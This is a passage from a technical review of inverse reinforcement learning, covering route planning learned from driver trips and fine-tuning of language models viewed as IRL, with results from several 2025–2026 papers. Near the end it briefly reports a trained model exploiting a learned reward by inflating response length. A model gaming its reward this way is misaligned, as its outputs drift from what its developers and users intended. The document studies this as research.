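Rawat and Rust correctly report 110 million trips and 360 million parameters, but only the lower end of their 16–24 per cent improvement in global route quality is global. That 16 per cent is a relative improvement, equal to 6.8 percentage points. The 24 per cent, also relative, is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in the nine test cities, because worldwide data for them were unavailable.

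Most of the gain came from the form of the reward. For driving in the nine cities, a linear reward raised the share of correct routes from 42.7 to 45.5 per cent, and the full reward raised it to 50.3. The best existing IRL method reached 50.1 with the same reward. Barnes and colleagues' method assumes that the expert makes softmax choices for the next H moves and takes the best route after that. With H = 1 the expert is Boltzmann-rational, and with unlimited H it follows the maximum-entropy model. H = 10 gave the best results and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy.

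The separate adjustments also corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the learner gave it a large bonus that offset the penalty for private roads. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable when posts blocked it, and the learner gave it a large negative reward. These adjustments correct the learner's M\R, and we can infer little from them about what drivers like. They improve the routes but would become wrong if someone locked the gate or removed the posts.

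How well a reward explains the trips also depends on the measure. The reward that added only the separate adjustments to the baseline predicted 49.3 per cent of routes exactly, compared with 45.5 per cent for the linear reward. But it gave the drivers' actual routes far lower probabilities. Its average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 26.7, compared with 3.9 for the linear reward.

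Even unlimited trips to every destination would leave the reward ambiguous, because potential shaping doesn't change the drivers' choices for any destination. The ambiguity is harmless when choosing among existing roads, even if some of them close. A new road is harder to handle, because the learner has no trips from which to set that road's separate adjustment and must rely on its features.

Route choice supports unusually strongly the claim that rewards are more succinct than policies. A table of rewards needs one number for each of the 360 million moves. A table of policies for every destination would need up to 200 million times as many numbers. Barnes and colleagues can also compute the rewards in advance, then answer each request with a fast search for the best route.

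### Text as a decision process

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP without a reward. If the text so far is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". The learner can therefore work out the next state after any action, including actions no writer took. This is true only while the model writes alone, because in a conversation the next state also depends on what the user says.

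*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) defines the demonstration set as pairs of a prompt and an expert's response. The expert is typically a person but can be a stronger language model. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to use these pairs, applies behavioural cloning to text by adjusting a model to make each token of the expert's responses more probable given the text before it.

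### Why fine-tuning is a form of IRL

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning is also a special case of IRL. They start from IQ-Learn, a method that Garg and colleagues proposed in 2021, which searches over action values Q instead of rewards. For a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 and γ = 1, any choice of Q determines a value function, a policy and a reward:

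V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

log π_Q(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

R(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})

The third line is the soft Bellman equation solved for the reward. IQ-Learn looks for the Q that maximises the expert's return minus the best achievable total of reward and entropy, which is V(s₀):

J(Q) = E[ Σ_t (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})) − V(s₀) ]

The expectation is over the expert's responses. Adding and subtracting V(s_t) in each term of the sum gives

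Σ_t (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})) = Σ_t (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)) + V(s₀) − V(s_H),

where s_H is the finished response. Nothing follows it, so V(s_H) is zero. V(s₀) cancels when we substitute this into J(Q), and what remains is

J(Q) = E[ Σ_t log π_Q(a_t|s_t) ].

This is the log-probability that fine-tuning maximises. The network's raw scores for the possible next tokens play the part of Q.

The proof assumes that the expert is soft-optimal and that a finished response has zero value. It also assumes no discounting, because with γ below 1 the same steps give a likelihood that weights later tokens less, whereas fine-tuning weights all tokens equally. Finally, the reward must have no penalty or restriction. This makes the result less surprising, because any policy that gives every token a positive probability can then be explained by some reward, so maximum-likelihood IRL adds nothing to copying the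 expert.

Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. That theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, which selects one reward from the many that fit. Their equivalence result holds only without such a penalty, so the theorem doesn't cover the reward implicit in ordinary fine-tuning.

### The reward of a single token

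Combining the second and third lines above gives

log π_Q(a|s) = R(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the text after the model adds token a.

The log-probability of a token is therefore the reward plus a potential-shaping term, and Li and colleagues use this log-probability as a reward for each token. It is also the feasible reward given by Cao and colleagues' theorem when v = 0.

The running example resembles text generation if it lasts three steps and has no discounting. A soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 starts in A and presses "right" three times. The table compares its true reward with two other rewards that explain its behaviour equally well.

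| Press | True reward | Log-probability at each press | Whole log-probability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" in A | 0 | −0.313 | 0 |
| "Right" in B | 1 | −0.313 | 0 |
| "Right" in B, last press | 1 | −0.693 | −1.320 |
| Total (before rounding) | 2 | −1.320 | −1.320 |

For every sequence of presses that starts in A, the true total is 3.32 higher than the other two. All three rewards therefore rank the sequences the same way, but they divide the total differently among the presses. The log-probability is lowest for the last press, although the expert earns 1 on that step. Demonstrations can't show how much each token contributed to a response, but if the assumptions hold, they can show how much better one whole response is than another to the same prompt.

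Using log-probabilities directly as rewards has a practical problem. They are never positive, so every additional token lowers the total and training favours short responses. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

Here π_SFT is the fine-tuned model and π_half the earlier copy. This step goes beyond shaping, because it can change which response has the highest total. A different behaviour model, which Zeng and colleagues describe for whole responses, can justify it. In that model, the expert starts from a default policy π₀ and chooses in proportion to π₀ exp(r/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the default. With π_half as the default and β = 1, r̂ is a reward that explains the fine-tuned model, though a different default would give a different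 reward.

In one illustration, Li and colleagues altered a correct calculation of overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward was low for the wrong digit and changed little for most other tokens. To test whether such rewards help with training, they fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 responses, then trained them further by reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The language model GPT-4o compared the final models' responses with those of the models before reinforcement learning. The table gives the range of win rates across the four models, with ties counted as half a win.

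| Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| r̂ at each token | 57.3–66.7 | 55.2–62.5 | 59.3–66.8 |
| Total of r̂ at the end | 46.6–65.6 | 49.8–60.3 | 47.3–64.5 |
| Log-probability alone | 44.5–50.6 | 40.3–48.1 | 42.7–48.8 |

Using the log-probability alone as the reward, as the equivalence implies, made the models worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, so the improvement depended on subtracting the earlier model's log-probability. Giving r̂ at each token worked better than giving its total at the end, but the two rewards rank whole responses identically. The difference in results is evidence about which reward is easier to learn from, but it doesn't help identify the writers' reward.

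### A reward over eight features

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the reward instead. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, its length and the proportions of five topics. A classifier learns to distinguish the example responses from the model's own using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is an example. As the model improves, PARED refits the classifier to the model's recent responses.

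The experts in the main experiments were language models, despite the title. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 responses, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own reward. The learner was a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions. The table gives win rates against that original model, excluding ties, as judged by another language model.

| Training | 4,000 examples | 500 examples |
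|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0 | – |
| Fine-tuning, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 73.8 | – |

DPO trains on pairs of responses, in this case the example as the better one and the model's own response as the worse one. PARED's lead over DPO is small, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. The results also varied between models. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, PARED after fine-tuning reached 61.8 per cent, while maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 75.9 per cent.

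The weights helped to explain why the method did poorly when Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier only once. Length had a positive weight, and responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the examples averaged 532. The win rate was only 58.1 per cent. Refitting the classifier kept responses near 648 tokens. Leaving length out of the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7 per cent even without refitting.

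Refitting makes it harder to regard the result as the expert's reward, because the classifier measures how the examples differ from the model's current responses. If the examples and responses had the same features, the classifier could do no better than guess, and every response would get the same reward. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching can also succeed with final weights that give no information about what the expert wants.

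### Many writers, single responses and one environment

A large set of human-written examples usually requires many writers, whose aims may conflict. If 60 per cent of them always answer briefly and 40 per cent always answer at length, pooling their responses suggests a mild preference for brief answers that none of them has. Learning a separate reward for each group solves this problem if the learner knows which group each response belongs to, as PARED does for its two audiences. Neither set of experiments tests the harder case of many human writers whose groups are unknown, because language models wrote the demonstrations in both.

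A dataset with one response per prompt also gives little information about what else the writer might have written. With the 128,000-token vocabulary of Llama 3, there are about 10⁵¹¹ possible responses of 100 tokens. After the first few tokens of a response, the learner has usually seen the preceding text only once. If it treated each preceding text separately, it would estimate the probability of the observed next token as 1, but a soft-optimal expert with finite rewards never chooses a token with probability 1. Fine-tuning avoids this only because the network applies what it learns from one text to others and training stops before the fit is perfect. The inferred reward therefore depends on the network and on when training stops, as well as on the writers.

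A second environment could show whether writers value particular words or the effects of those words, but changing the prompt doesn't provide one because every prompt has the same transition rule. If a writer uses technical terms because the intended readers understand them, a reward for technical terms fits the examples as well as a reward for being understood. The two rewards favor different responses for readers who don't know the terms, just as a reward for pressing "right" and a reward for being in B favor different actions after someone swaps the buttons. Responses to adults and children could help to distinguish the two rewards if the learner fitted one reward to both sets of responses. PARED fits a separate reward to each audience, so it doesn't make this comparison.

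### Is an explicit reward worth having?

The best argument for an explicit reward is that it can score responses no expert wrote. Fine-tuning, like other behavioural cloning, doesn't correct the model when its own errors lead to situations the expert's examples don't cover. A reward can score the model's own attempts, and in the Qwen experiment this raised the win rate from 79.0 to 85.8 per cent without new examples. A reward can also be used to select among finished responses without further training. The response PARED scored highest out of 16 from another model beat a randomly chosen one in 58.2 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Developers can also inspect a reward that consists of a short list of weights.

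However, the equivalence result implies that an unrestricted reward contains no information about the writers beyond what fine-tuning already uses, so any improvement has to come from the additional training or from assumptions about the reward. PARED's assumptions rely partly on helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27-billion-parameter language model, much larger than the one it trains. Those scores add judgements that the demonstrations don't contain, so the results don't show that demonstrations alone are enough. An explicit reward also gives the model something to exploit, as the growth in response length shows.

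The evidence so far supports using such rewards to improve a fine-tuned model, if someone checks the results independently. It gives much weaker support for interpreting the rewards as a description of what the writers wanted. Route planners have a better case for an explicit reward, because the same road costs apply to every destination and planners can test the predicted routes against trips drivers actually made.
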